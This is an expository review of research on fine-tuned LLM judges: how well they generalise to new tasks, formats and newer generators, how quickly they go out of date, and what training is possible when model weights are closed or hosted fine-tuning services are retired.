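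Similar accuracy in the old and new areas is a poor reason to skip collecting new labels, because a correction may still transfer badly. Suppose a corrected judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one new area, 25% of the first half and 75% of the second are correct, so the probabilities are exactly right. In another, 75% of the first half and 25% of the second are correct, so every probability is off by 0.50. Overall accuracy is 50% in both areas. In the experiments, the difference in accuracy between areas was only weakly related to how well a correction transferred, with a correlation of 0.25 and a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new area from unlabeled answers alone, unless it assumes something about how the areas are related.

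Their labels came from automatic checks of correctness, mostly against known answers. Human grades of open-ended responses are noisier, so 16 of them may not be enough. The 100 to 200 grades used in the Upwork test are a safer target for five-point scales.

The corrections that can improve a ranking are harder to replace because there is more to learn, though some transfer in part. The rubric bank worked with new judges, and soft prompts trained on the shopping replies improved every model's agreement with people on a separate toxicity dataset, though the best alpha there was only 0.62. Human-Residual Steering transferred poorly between benchmarks, so a team that relies on it would need new human grades and another round of training for each quality it wants to measure.

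## Whether a trained evaluator holds up on new tasks and newer models

Replacing a trained evaluator takes new data and another round of training, whereas a few hundred new grades are enough to replace an outdated correction. The evaluator's value therefore depends on how long it stays accurate. Critics argue that training teaches a model one task in one format and that the model will fail on anything else, while supporters expect it to learn a general skill of judging. Even if the task stays the same, newer models may write responses unlike any in the training data.

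### Four evaluators on each other's tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for the critics in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They ran four of the 2023 evaluators on one another's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper under the same title. The first three columns of results give agreement with the labels, and the last gives Pearson's correlation.

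| Evaluator | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM's test (human labels) | Auto-J's test (human labels) | Prometheus's test (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B, choosing between two responses | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each response | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
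| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus did better than GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test, partly because it had learned to imitate the earlier version of GPT-4 that supplied the labels. When it had to choose between two responses, it agreed with people on only 29% of PandaLM's pairs, which is worse than guessing among A, B and a tie. Letting it grade each response separately and comparing the grades raised agreement to 45%. Prometheus gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5, so many pairs probably ended in a tie. On Auto-J's test, the same change raised agreement from 16% to 48%, ahead of both JudgeLM and PandaLM. Prometheus could therefore judge unfamiliar responses to some extent, but only in the format it was trained on.

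The evaluators in Huang and colleagues' table lost the most when the test format changed. This is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that each evaluator does best on its own kind of test and drops sharply elsewhere. The pairwise evaluators did reasonably well on each other's questions. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM. On Prometheus's test, the only pairwise evaluator to come close to GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.636 was Auto-J, which was also the only one of the four trained on both formats. A smaller change of format also hurt performance. On the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, the four evaluators scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

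The trained judges do worse on LLMBar, a benchmark of response pairs in which only one response follows the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong response looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The trained judges picked the right response in 17% to 47% of these pairs, and GPT-4 in 64% to 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so surface appeal seems to have often misled the trained judges. Even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the best of them scored 70%, against GPT-4's 93.5%.

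These figures show that the four evaluators were poor substitutes for GPT-4. They don't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because there are no LLMBar results for the same models before fine-tuning. A 7B model from 2023 may have been just as easy to fool before it was fine-tuned.

### The case that a trained judge is only a classifier

Huang and colleagues attribute all these failures to training on one task with one prompt, which they say turns the judge into a "task-specific classifier". It maps a familiar kind of input to a familiar set of labels and no longer responds to instructions.

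To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four evaluators' training sets. The first was Vicuna-7B, which generated its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with its output layer replaced by one that could only produce a label or a score. The third was DeBERTaV3-large, a model about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna that processes text but doesn't generate it. If judging draws on a language model's wider abilities, DeBERTa should do much worse.

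| Test | Vicuna writing text | Vicuna giving a label or score | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| PandaLM's | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Auto-J's | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus's | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa kept up on three of the four tests but fell behind on Auto-J's, possibly because many items there exceed the 512 tokens it can read. The three judges also made much the same decisions. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

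Huang and colleagues also argue that new instructions had little effect. They asked Auto-J and Prometheus to judge a single quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, then repeated the test with each judge's original, general prompt. On the accuracy of answers to questions, Auto-J scored 58.3% with the specific instruction and 59.6% with the general prompt. On toxicity, Prometheus scored 77.1% with the specific instruction and 81.2% with the general prompt. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain a verdict before giving it, both kept their usual format and gave no explanation first.

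In one clear exception, telling Auto-J to judge safety raised its score on pairs that tested safety from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it still responded to some instructions. Another reported failure is not limited to trained judges. Adding sample judgments to the prompt cut JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%.

The DeBERTa result may reveal more about the tests than about the judges. If simple cues can sort most of the pairs, a shallow classifier and a careful judge will get similar scores. On LLMBar's adversarial sets, where those cues favor the wrong answer, DeBERTa did somewhat better than all four published evaluators, at 27% to 55%. Huang and colleagues suggest that learning to write fluent text also makes a model favor it. If so, the bias comes from the base model rather than its training as a judge.

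It's also unclear how much ability these models had before they were trained as judges. Vicuna-13B, for example, failed to produce a pair of scores for most of JudgeLM's test questions before this training. There is good evidence that trained judges didn't follow new formats or most new instructions, but only weak evidence that training destroyed a skill they once had. Huang and colleagues still propose using a trained judge, in a system called CascadedEval that passes the judge's low-confidence cases to GPT-4.

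### Broader training data and stronger base models

These were small models from 2023, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and most had learned a single format, so their results may not apply to all trained judges. FLAMe trained on 102 tasks and FARE on five kinds of judging, and both improved on their base models across a range of benchmarks, which is good evidence that a trained judge need not be narrow. However, both had already been trained on the formats used in those benchmarks. They avoided the problem that Prometheus had with pairs, but we don't know how they would handle a format missing from their training data.

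Later evaluators also hold up better than their base models on responses from a more recent generator. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write six answers to each of 650 questions. Judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, and the researchers counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict.

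Feng and colleagues tested six trained judges, and five were more consistent than their base models. Skywork's 8B judge contradicted itself on 44.0% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for its Llama base model. For a 7B successor to Prometheus, the rate fell from 81.5% to 52.8%. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. The researchers suspect that this small model overfitted to biases in its training data.

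Qwen3-4B, a small general model from 2025, contradicted itself on 38.8% of pairs, fewer than any of the six trained judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 25.0%. The rate for people was 33.2% on a sample of 50 questions, with different people seeing each order. Consistency is a limited measure, since a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. The study suggests that training improves a given base model, but switching to a newer base model may help more.

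### FairJudge and the reward for consistency

A more direct approach is to train for the qualities that the 2023 evaluators lacked. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, tried to make a judge follow rubrics, ignore irrelevant features and give compatible answers in pairwise and pointwise evaluation. In their example of incompatible answers, DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers around the world trying to reduce waste. When it scored them separately, it gave one a 6, because the rewrite had dropped the global scale of the effort, and the other an 8. When asked to compare the two, it declared a tie.

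The training data, about 16,000 examples, came from JudgeLM's records, so the labels go back to GPT-4 and not to people. The team trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that can also read images, in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the input includes a rubric, and in some examples the model has to write the rubric itself.
2. DPO then teaches the model to prefer judgments that stay the same when the order, length or formatting of the responses changes.
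3. Finally, GRPO rewards judgments that fit a shared set of reference scores.

In the last stage, if the two responses have reference scores g₁ and g₂, the rewards are

pairwise: R = 2 if the verdict matches the order of g₁ and g₂, and 0 otherwise;

pointwise: R = max(0, 2 − |g − s|), where s is the judge's score and g the reference score.

If the reference scores are 8 and 6, choosing the first response earns 2, declaring a tie earns 0, and scoring the first response 7 earns 1. These formulas reward the judge's own scores and its pairwise verdict for matching the same reference, which should make contradictions between the two rarer as the judge learns to match it. The formulas never compare the scores with the verdict directly.

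| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B before training | FairJudge-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM's human labels | 69.6% | 76.8% |
| RewardBench | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Human judgments of responses about images, average of ten sets | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Pointwise and pairwise verdicts that fit together | 60.6% | 65.5% |

FairJudge scored 76.8% on PandaLM's test, about a point higher than the GPT-4 result that Huang and colleagues reported. Without the last stage of training, it scored 74.5%. On the ten image sets, FairJudge got worse on three but improved on average, so learning to judge text had not destroyed the model's other abilities. These image results are the best evidence against the classifier argument, because JudgeLM's records contain only text. In the same study, the older evaluators did badly on RewardBench, where JudgeLM scored 46.6% and PandaLM scored 53.0%.

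FairJudge only partly solves the problem of inconsistency. Its two kinds of verdict still conflicted in more than a third of cases, and the benchmark used to measure this came from the same process as the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say they haven't covered every rubric, domain or subtle bias.

These tests leave the objection about instructions largely unanswered, because a judge can score well on all of them by applying one general standard. A better test would have the judge compare the same two responses under two rubrics that call for opposite verdicts, such as one that rewards brevity and one that rewards completeness. A classifier like the ones Huang and colleagues describe would choose the same response both times.

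### How long an evaluator stays accurate

The other risk for a trained evaluator is that the models it grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (September 2025) with a weaker, mostly older group of generators that included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and a stronger group that included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B.

The researchers took their main questions from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style math problems with known answers. Each generator answered every problem 20 times. The weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing which model wrote which answer.

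They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both, which makes nine settings. In each setting, one judge learned from the weaker generators' answers and another from the stronger generators' answers. Write A(W, S) for the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on weaker answers (W) and tested on stronger ones (S), and likewise for the other combinations. The main measures are

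FutureProof = A(W, S) − A(W, W)

RefreshAdvantage = A(S, S) − A(W, S)

BackCompatibility = A(S, W) − A(W, W)

QuestionGen = accuracy on new questions − accuracy on questions used in training.

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades answers from stronger generators. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from training the judge on those answers instead of the older models' answers. BackCompatibility shows whether the retrained judge can still grade the older models. For QuestionGen, the answers are new in both cases, and only the questions may have appeared in training.

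Ministral-8B, trained with both methods, shows how the measures work. These are its scores on new questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Ministral-8B | Tested on weaker answers | Tested on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Trained on weaker answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Trained on stronger answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |

FutureProof is 53.3 − 56.7, or about −3.5 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. RefreshAdvantage is 60.9 − 53.3, or 7.6 points, the largest in the study. The paper's text lists that figure for Mistral-24B with DPO, but that judge's gain is 4.4 points in the published scores. BackCompatibility is 58.8 − 56.7, or 2.1 points, so the retrained judge was better even on the older models' answers.

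The next table summarizes all nine settings, using averages calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the same comparison for the three models before they were trained as judges.

| Measure on DeepScaleR | Range, in points | Average | Average for untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.5 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 0.3 to 7.6 | 4.1 | – |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to 2.1 | −1.1 | – |
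| QuestionGen | −10.2 to 0.6 | −4.9 | −0.3 |

All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on old responses struggle with new ones. But the untrained models lost almost exactly as much accuracy on average. Much of the drop may therefore come from the stronger models' answers being harder to judge. The way the researchers built the pairs makes this likely, because a question yields a pair only if the generator gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. This excludes many of the hardest questions for weak models and many of the easiest for strong ones, so the strong set has harder questions. However, the untrained models were close to guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.

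RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that evaluators become outdated, because it compares two judges on the same test. It was positive in all nine settings, but very small with supervised fine-tuning alone (0.3 to 2.0 points) and larger when the training included DPO (4.0 to 7.6 points). However, the judge trained on stronger answers was also trained on harder questions, so some of the gain may come from those questions rather than from newer models' writing.

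An outdated judge was still far better than an untrained one, which matters more than the drop for a team deciding whether to retrain. With both training methods, which gave the best judges, those trained on weaker answers achieved between 76% and 87% of the improvement that training on stronger answers would have brought.

New questions reduced the trained judges' accuracy more than new generators did. The judges scored 4.9 points lower on average on questions they hadn't seen in training, while the untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the gap can't be explained by difficulty. Mistral-24B, the most accurate judge, lost the most, falling from 81.3% to 71.1% in one setting. It had apparently learned something about particular problems, perhaps their answers, that didn't help with others. A developer who tests an evaluator only on familiar questions could overestimate its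 accuracy on new ones by ten points.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. There, FutureProof ranged from −1.8 to −0.1 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4. A math judge may therefore become outdated faster than one that grades factual answers, and need retraining more often.

### Continued training instead of a fresh start

A team may not have to retrain a judge from the base model. Singh and colleagues first trained judges with DPO on answers from weaker generators, then trained them further on answers from stronger ones. They tried two values of β, which controls how closely DPO keeps a model to its starting point. The table shows the judges' accuracy on the stronger generators' answers to new questions.

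| Judge | Weaker answers only | Continued, β = 0.1 | Continued, β = 1 | Trained afresh on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

On new questions, continued training left most of the gap open for the two Mistral models, although Singh and colleagues write that it nearly closes the gap. With β at 1, it recovered about half of the gain for Llama, none for Ministral and a sixth for Mistral-24B. With β at 0.1, Llama did better, but the other two ended up worse than before. Results were better on familiar questions, where continued training recovered between a quarter and two-thirds of the gain.

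Another training method or a mixture of old and new data might work better. On this evidence, though, a team that wants the full benefit of new data should retrain from the base model.

### From verified answers to human judgments

All the labels in the shelf-life study come from checking answers against a known solution, but some of its lessons should also apply to evaluators trained on human judgments. An evaluator can become familiar with particular questions whatever the source of its labels, so a fair test needs new prompts as well as new responses. Training on examples from current generators probably helps too, since an evaluator can't learn about a kind of response it never sees.

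An evaluator of human preferences could become outdated faster than a math judge. A correct answer to a math problem stays correct, but people who see better chatbots may come to expect more, or tire of a style they used to like. Newer models may also differ less in correctness and more in tone or length, where people often disagree. If the qualities people value stay the same, however, the preference evaluator could become outdated more slowly than the math judge.

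*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives some idea of how much less an evaluator may agree with people on new data. Le, Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as a scalar reward model on one set of preferences and tested it on others. A model trained on human preferences that Anthropic published in 2022 agreed with 67.8% of the human preferences in HelpSteer3, from 2025, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on HelpSteer3 itself.

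That gap of almost 12 points is larger than any RefreshAdvantage on DeepScaleR, but age is probably not the whole reason. The gap was just as large in the opposite direction, with the HelpSteer3 model scoring 61.0% on Anthropic's data, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on that data. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's set, and the prompts and grading rules also differ. Le and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. Across all their datasets, some of which have labels from models, training on one and testing on another lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points.

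They also tried to make a reward model transfer better by penalizing changes to its hidden states during training. The penalty removed most of the extra loss from using a weaker model's labels, but nearly all of the 5.2 points remained. If the graders behind two datasets have different standards, the model can't learn which one to apply by staying close to its original state.

Evaluators trained on human ratings have a longer history in machine translation. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested such evaluators on biomedical text and found that they lost substantially more accuracy in the new domain than measures based on word matching did. They also lost more than pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on human ratings, which suggests that the training itself, and not just the difficulty of biomedical text, made the evaluators less robust.

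Trained evaluators may still be unreliable on new tasks. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) added instructions about audience and purpose to translation requests. A prompted judge rated the new translations higher, while XCOMET, a trained evaluator, rated them lower. The two disagreed on 21% to 50% of items from conversations and social media but on only about 10% of more formal text. XCOMET's training may have led it to mark down translations that were suitably informal, but the formal reference translations it was given for comparison may also have contributed.

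A trained evaluator could become outdated even if no new generator appears, because people's judgments of the same responses can change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed participants' moral preferences over several sessions and trained models on their earlier answers. In one case, the models' error rose significantly with the number of questions answered since training.

None of these studies repeats the shelf-life experiment with human judgments, which would mean training an evaluator on judgments of older models' responses and testing it on new judgments of newer models' responses to comparable prompts. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* partly tests this. All its test votes were more recent than its training votes, and its reward model still did slightly better than the prompted judges. But it has only one test period, so it can't show how quickly the advantage fades.

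### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could have models from three periods, for instance early 2024, early 2025 and late 2026, answer the same prompts, which would have to be different from the prompts used to train the evaluator. Several people would then compare pairs of responses from the same period under a single rubric. They would make all the comparisons within a few weeks so that a change in taste couldn't be mistaken for a change in the responses.

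One evaluator would train on judgments of the oldest responses, a second on the same number of judgments of the newest, and a third on the oldest and then the newest. All three should start from the same strong open-weight model, and the test should also include that model without training and the best prompted judge available. If T is the evaluator trained on old responses and U the untrained model, the loss due to aging is

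D = [A(T, new) − A(U, new)] − [A(T, old) − A(U, old)].

This removes the effect of anything that makes the newer responses harder for both judges. If D is near zero, the trained evaluator has kept its advantage over the untrained judge, even if its accuracy has fallen. In the shelf-life study, the averages for trained and untrained judges would give a D of about −0.1 points on DeepScaleR. If exactly one of the two judges is right on 30% of pairs, detecting a three-point drop in the advantage at two standard errors would take about 2,700 pairs from each period.

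To test whether training teaches judgment in general, the same people should also grade some of the responses under rubrics and in formats that none of the evaluators has seen. Some of these rubrics should reverse the usual preference. If an evaluator has learned to judge in general, its verdicts should change when people's verdicts do. Comparing it with the untrained model would show whether training made it better or worse at this.

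A year later, a new sample of people from the same population could grade the oldest responses again. If their verdicts differed from the original ones by more than two such samples normally differ, the evaluator would need new labels, even if it handled newer models' responses as well as older ones.

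## What can be trained when the weights are closed

Retraining an outdated evaluator means changing its weights. If the model is closed, only its owner and any customers who buy fine-tuning from the owner can do this. Many of the leading models are closed, and how much this limits the usefulness of trained evaluators depends on whether the closed model writes the responses, judges them, or supplies labels for training a judge.

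An evaluator can judge a closed model's responses without access to that model's weights, because it needs only the text of the prompt and the response. Feng and colleagues, for instance, had judges built on open-weight models compare answers from Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The only limit is what the closed model's owner chooses to show. An evaluator trained to find the faulty step in a solution can't do so if the service hides the reasoning and returns only the final answer.

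Outsiders need the owner's consent to train a closed model as an evaluator. Owners have sometimes given this consent by selling fine-tuning, but they can withdraw it. Owners can also train their own models, as Google did when it made FLAMe from PaLM-2-24B.

A closed model's verdicts are text, so they are technically easy to use as training labels. However, the contract with the model's owner may forbid this.

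### Four levels of access

What a team can do with a judge depends on how much of the model it can reach.

| Access | What becomes possible | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text and scores | Changing the prompt or rubric, correcting the scores, fitting a regression to the judge's explanations | Seeing from a single answer how close the decision was |
| Token probabilities | Correcting the judge's probability for each grade | Training the judge itself |
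| Hosted fine-tuning | Training on the team's own labels, with the methods the owner offers | Choosing another training method, or keeping a copy of the trained model |
| Weights, gradients and hidden states | Any training method, including soft prompts and steering | – |

Quantile matching, learned rubrics and Bridge require only text and scores. Maia Polo and colleagues designed Bridge, a statistical correction, to work with any API (the interface through which a program uses a hosted model). They point out that fine-tuning is often impractical with few human labels and can be impossible when a team reaches its judge only through an API.

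Token probabilities save work. If the service returns the probability of each possible verdict, Bridge needs one call per item instead of many. But this works properly only when the judge gives its verdict immediately. A judge that reasons first bases its verdict on whatever reasoning it happened to write, so the probability from one attempt can mislead. The correct value is an average over all the reasoning the judge might have written:

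P(k | x) = Σᵣ P(k | x, r) · P(r | x),

where x is the item, k the verdict and r the reasoning.

Suppose a judge detects a factual error in response B on 60% of its attempts and then prefers response A with probability 0.95. On its other attempts it misses the error and prefers A with probability 0.30. Its overall probability of preferring A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, but the token probabilities from a single call would give 0.95 or 0.30. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore ask a reasoning judge the same question repeatedly and count the verdicts. Fifty attempts would estimate the 0.69 with a standard error of about 0.07 from text output alone. This makes token probabilities less of an advantage with judges that reason before they answer.

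Experiments by Lyu and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B give a rough measure of how much each level of access helps. Dirichlet calibration, which calculates each corrected probability from the judge's probabilities for all the grades, was the best correction that used only the judge's output. It reduced the distance from the human grades by 83% as much as fine-tuning did, compared with 39% for temperature scaling and 94% for steering.

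A team with access only to token probabilities could therefore have gotten most of the benefit. Access to the model's internals seems to have mattered more for ranking responses, since steering also improved the ranking. But the four judges in the study were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ for a much stronger closed model.

Steering and soft prompts leave every weight unchanged but still don't work with a closed model. Both have to be learned with gradients, which show how each number should change to reduce the loss, and computing these requires access to the model's layers. Users also can't type a soft prompt into an ordinary prompt, because its vectors don't correspond to words.

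In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the model's owner trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own servers. The customer can use only the training methods the owner offers. FARE's rejection sampling would work in principle, because each round is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues' self-distillation would work only if the owner offered it, because it compares two full sets of next-token probabilities at every step. A scalar reward model needs a new output layer, which the customer can't add.

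### GPT-judge, an evaluator trained through a hosted service

One of the earliest fine-tuned evaluators was built this way for *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers graded the models' answers themselves, which was slow, so they also trained a model to do it.

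The researchers built their evaluator, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The training data contained about 15,500 answers from models, each labeled true or false by a person, and 6,900 reference answers that the researchers had written. GPT-judge reads a question and an answer, and its score is the probability it assigns to the word "yes", so the team relied on the API for token probabilities as well as fine-tuning. The API returned probabilities only for the most likely words. For about 40% of the GPT-3 answers used as a test, "yes" wasn't among them, and the team counted the score as zero.

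Lin and colleagues tested GPT-judge on unfamiliar generators by leaving out one family of models at a time, training on the others, and comparing the verdicts on the missing family with human labels. They report an accuracy of 90% to 96%. The table shows the largest model in each family and a human participant whose answers were not in the training data. The first results column shows the score from assigning every answer the more common label. The second shows the score from BLEURT, an automatic similarity measure, which the team used to check whether an answer was closer to a true or a false reference answer.

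| Who wrote the answers | Same label every time | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 79.6% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-J, 6B | 73.3% | 79.8% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 70.5% | 75.3% | 91.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8B | 53.9% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| A person | 94% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

The result for UnifiedQA is the most impressive, although it's the lowest of the four model scores. UnifiedQA's answers were almost evenly split between true and false, and they look quite different from those of the GPT models. The 96.2% for GPT-3 is less impressive because about 80% of its answers were false.

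On the person's answers, GPT-judge did worse than a program that marked everything true. It had trouble with long or qualified answers, which were rare in its training data. Asked what ugly ducklings become when they grow up, the person replied that in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale the duckling becomes a beautiful swan, and GPT-judge marked this false. Its accuracy fell to 79.8% when a different prompt led GPT-3 to write longer answers. An evaluator like this may become less reliable as models learn to give careful, detailed answers.

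GPT-judge ranked the models within each family in the same order as people did, which was its main purpose. Lin and colleagues never intended it for questions outside TruthfulQA, and its training data included all 817 of the benchmark's questions.

GPT-judge became unusable because OpenAI retired the model it was built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a record of retired models and services, shows that the company announced in August 2023 that it would shut down its original fine-tuning service and every model customers had made with it, effective January 4, 2024. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 to customers who had fine-tuned Curie, GPT-judge's base model. OpenAI stopped accepting new training on davinci-002 on October 28, 2024, and scheduled the existing fine-tuned versions for removal on October 23, 2026. For new training it then recommended GPT-4o mini, which will shut down in January 2027.

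The open replacement for GPT-judge is *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built on Meta's Llama 2 7B after Curie became unavailable. A companion model grades whether answers are informative. The institute intends both for grading new models on the original questions and warns that they may fail on other prompts, so the replacement has the same narrow purpose as GPT-judge. But anyone can keep a copy, so a company can't make it unavailable by retiring a service.

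The change of grader complicates comparisons with older results. If GPT-judge graded one model in 2022 and the Llama judge graded another in 2024, the models' scores might differ because of the grader. A researcher who still has the older model's answers can check by grading them with the Llama judge, but nobody can run the 2024 answers through the original GPT-judge.

### Hosted fine-tuning in December 2026

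OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. The dates come from OpenAI's current list of retirements, except the October date, which comes from its earlier record.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train new ones |
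| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and davinci-002 |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining self-serve customers can no longer start new training |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, together with their fine-tuned versions |

An existing customer could still fine-tune GPT-4.1 as an evaluator in the first days of January, but the evaluator would stop working about a week later. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a retired model. That might let a large customer keep its evaluator running, but probably not a university group.

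OpenAI also gave only three months' notice of the January 14 shutdown, announcing it on October 14. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Three months may not be enough to choose a new base model, train it and check its judgments against people's, particularly if the old training data needs new labels.

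Providers also retire the models behind prompted judges. GPT-5, one of the four judges in the Upwork study of November 2026, shuts down on December 11, 2026. The corrections fitted to its scores will be useless to anyone who has to switch to another model. The same goes for the adjustments that Maia Polo and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.1, which shuts down in January.

OpenAI also retired a feature for storing prompts on its servers in November, and it advised customers to copy the text into their own programs. Customers can't copy a fine-tuned model in the same way and have to rebuild it from their labels, so a team that fine-tunes a hosted model should keep those labels in its own files.

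Like OpenAI, Google and Amazon have sold fine-tuning of closed models. Google has offered it for some of its Gemini models, and Amazon for its own Nova models and, starting in 2024, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. These services typically cover selected models, which may not include the owner's newest. Before relying on one, a team should check whether the base model can be trained today, when it will be retired, and whether the service returns token probabilities, since not all closed models provide them.

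### Closed models as a source of labels

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for the well-known evaluators of 2023. Whether a team may do the same depends on its contract. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers own the output they receive but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. They may fine-tune OpenAI's own models on it, and they may use it to develop models meant mainly to classify or organize data if they don't distribute or sell those models to others.

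An evaluator that returns only a grade is arguably a classifier. On that reading, a company could train one on GPT-4's verdicts and use it internally, but publishing the weights would take it outside the exception. An evaluator that writes long critiques is harder to call a classifier. Even outside the exception, neither would necessarily be a breach, because the ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI's products, and it isn't obvious that a small grader does.

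The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has the same ban, "except for a Permitted Exception". This is a defined term, so a customer should check the definition in its own contract before assuming that the older exceptions still apply. OpenAI may suspend a customer that violates the agreement, and the clause that normally protects both sides from claims for indirect damages doesn't cover a customer that breaks these restrictions.

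OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, also forbid using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid customers from using its services to train competing AI models without its approval, and its *K12 Terms* for schools contain the same restriction. In 2024, Vu and colleagues warned that training an evaluator on a closed model's output might breach such terms, citing Google's and OpenAI's.

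Human labels reduce this problem but may not remove it. OpenAI's ban covers all output, not just verdicts, so an evaluator trained on human grades of GPT-5's answers would still be trained on OpenAI's output. FLAMe's collection excluded labels from models but included conversations from Chatbot Arena, where closed models wrote some of the answers. The contracts bind OpenAI's customers, and it's less clear what they mean for someone who downloads a public dataset.

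A team that wants cheap labels with less legal risk can generate them with an open-weight model, after checking its licence. A team that trains on human judgments can likewise have people grade responses from open-weight models, but the training data may then be less representative of the closed models the evaluator has to grade.

### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Supporters of training can reply that they no longer need closed models. In 2026, the open-weight Kimi-K3 scored higher on JudgeBench than Xu and colleagues had reported for GPT-5 a year earlier. The two studies may have scored the judges slightly differently, but open-weight models have clearly become much better judges. A smaller model can also be enough for a particular task, such as using trained vectors to grade replies to online shoppers.

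This reply is strongest for matters of taste, such as the website votes in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, because human votes contain information about preferences that a stronger model might not have. When the strongest closed model is much better than others at finding errors, a team would often do better to prompt it than to train a weaker model.

A team may also be unable to train a model whose weights are public. The strongest open-weight models are usually far larger than the ones behind most trained evaluators, and a group that can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a few processors may be unable to fine-tune one many times that size. Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model let such a group train a larger model than it could run itself. Companies that host and fine-tune open-weight models can provide the same service, and if one of them shuts down, the customer can take the base model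 elsewhere. Customers can also keep the evaluator if the contract lets them download the trained weights.

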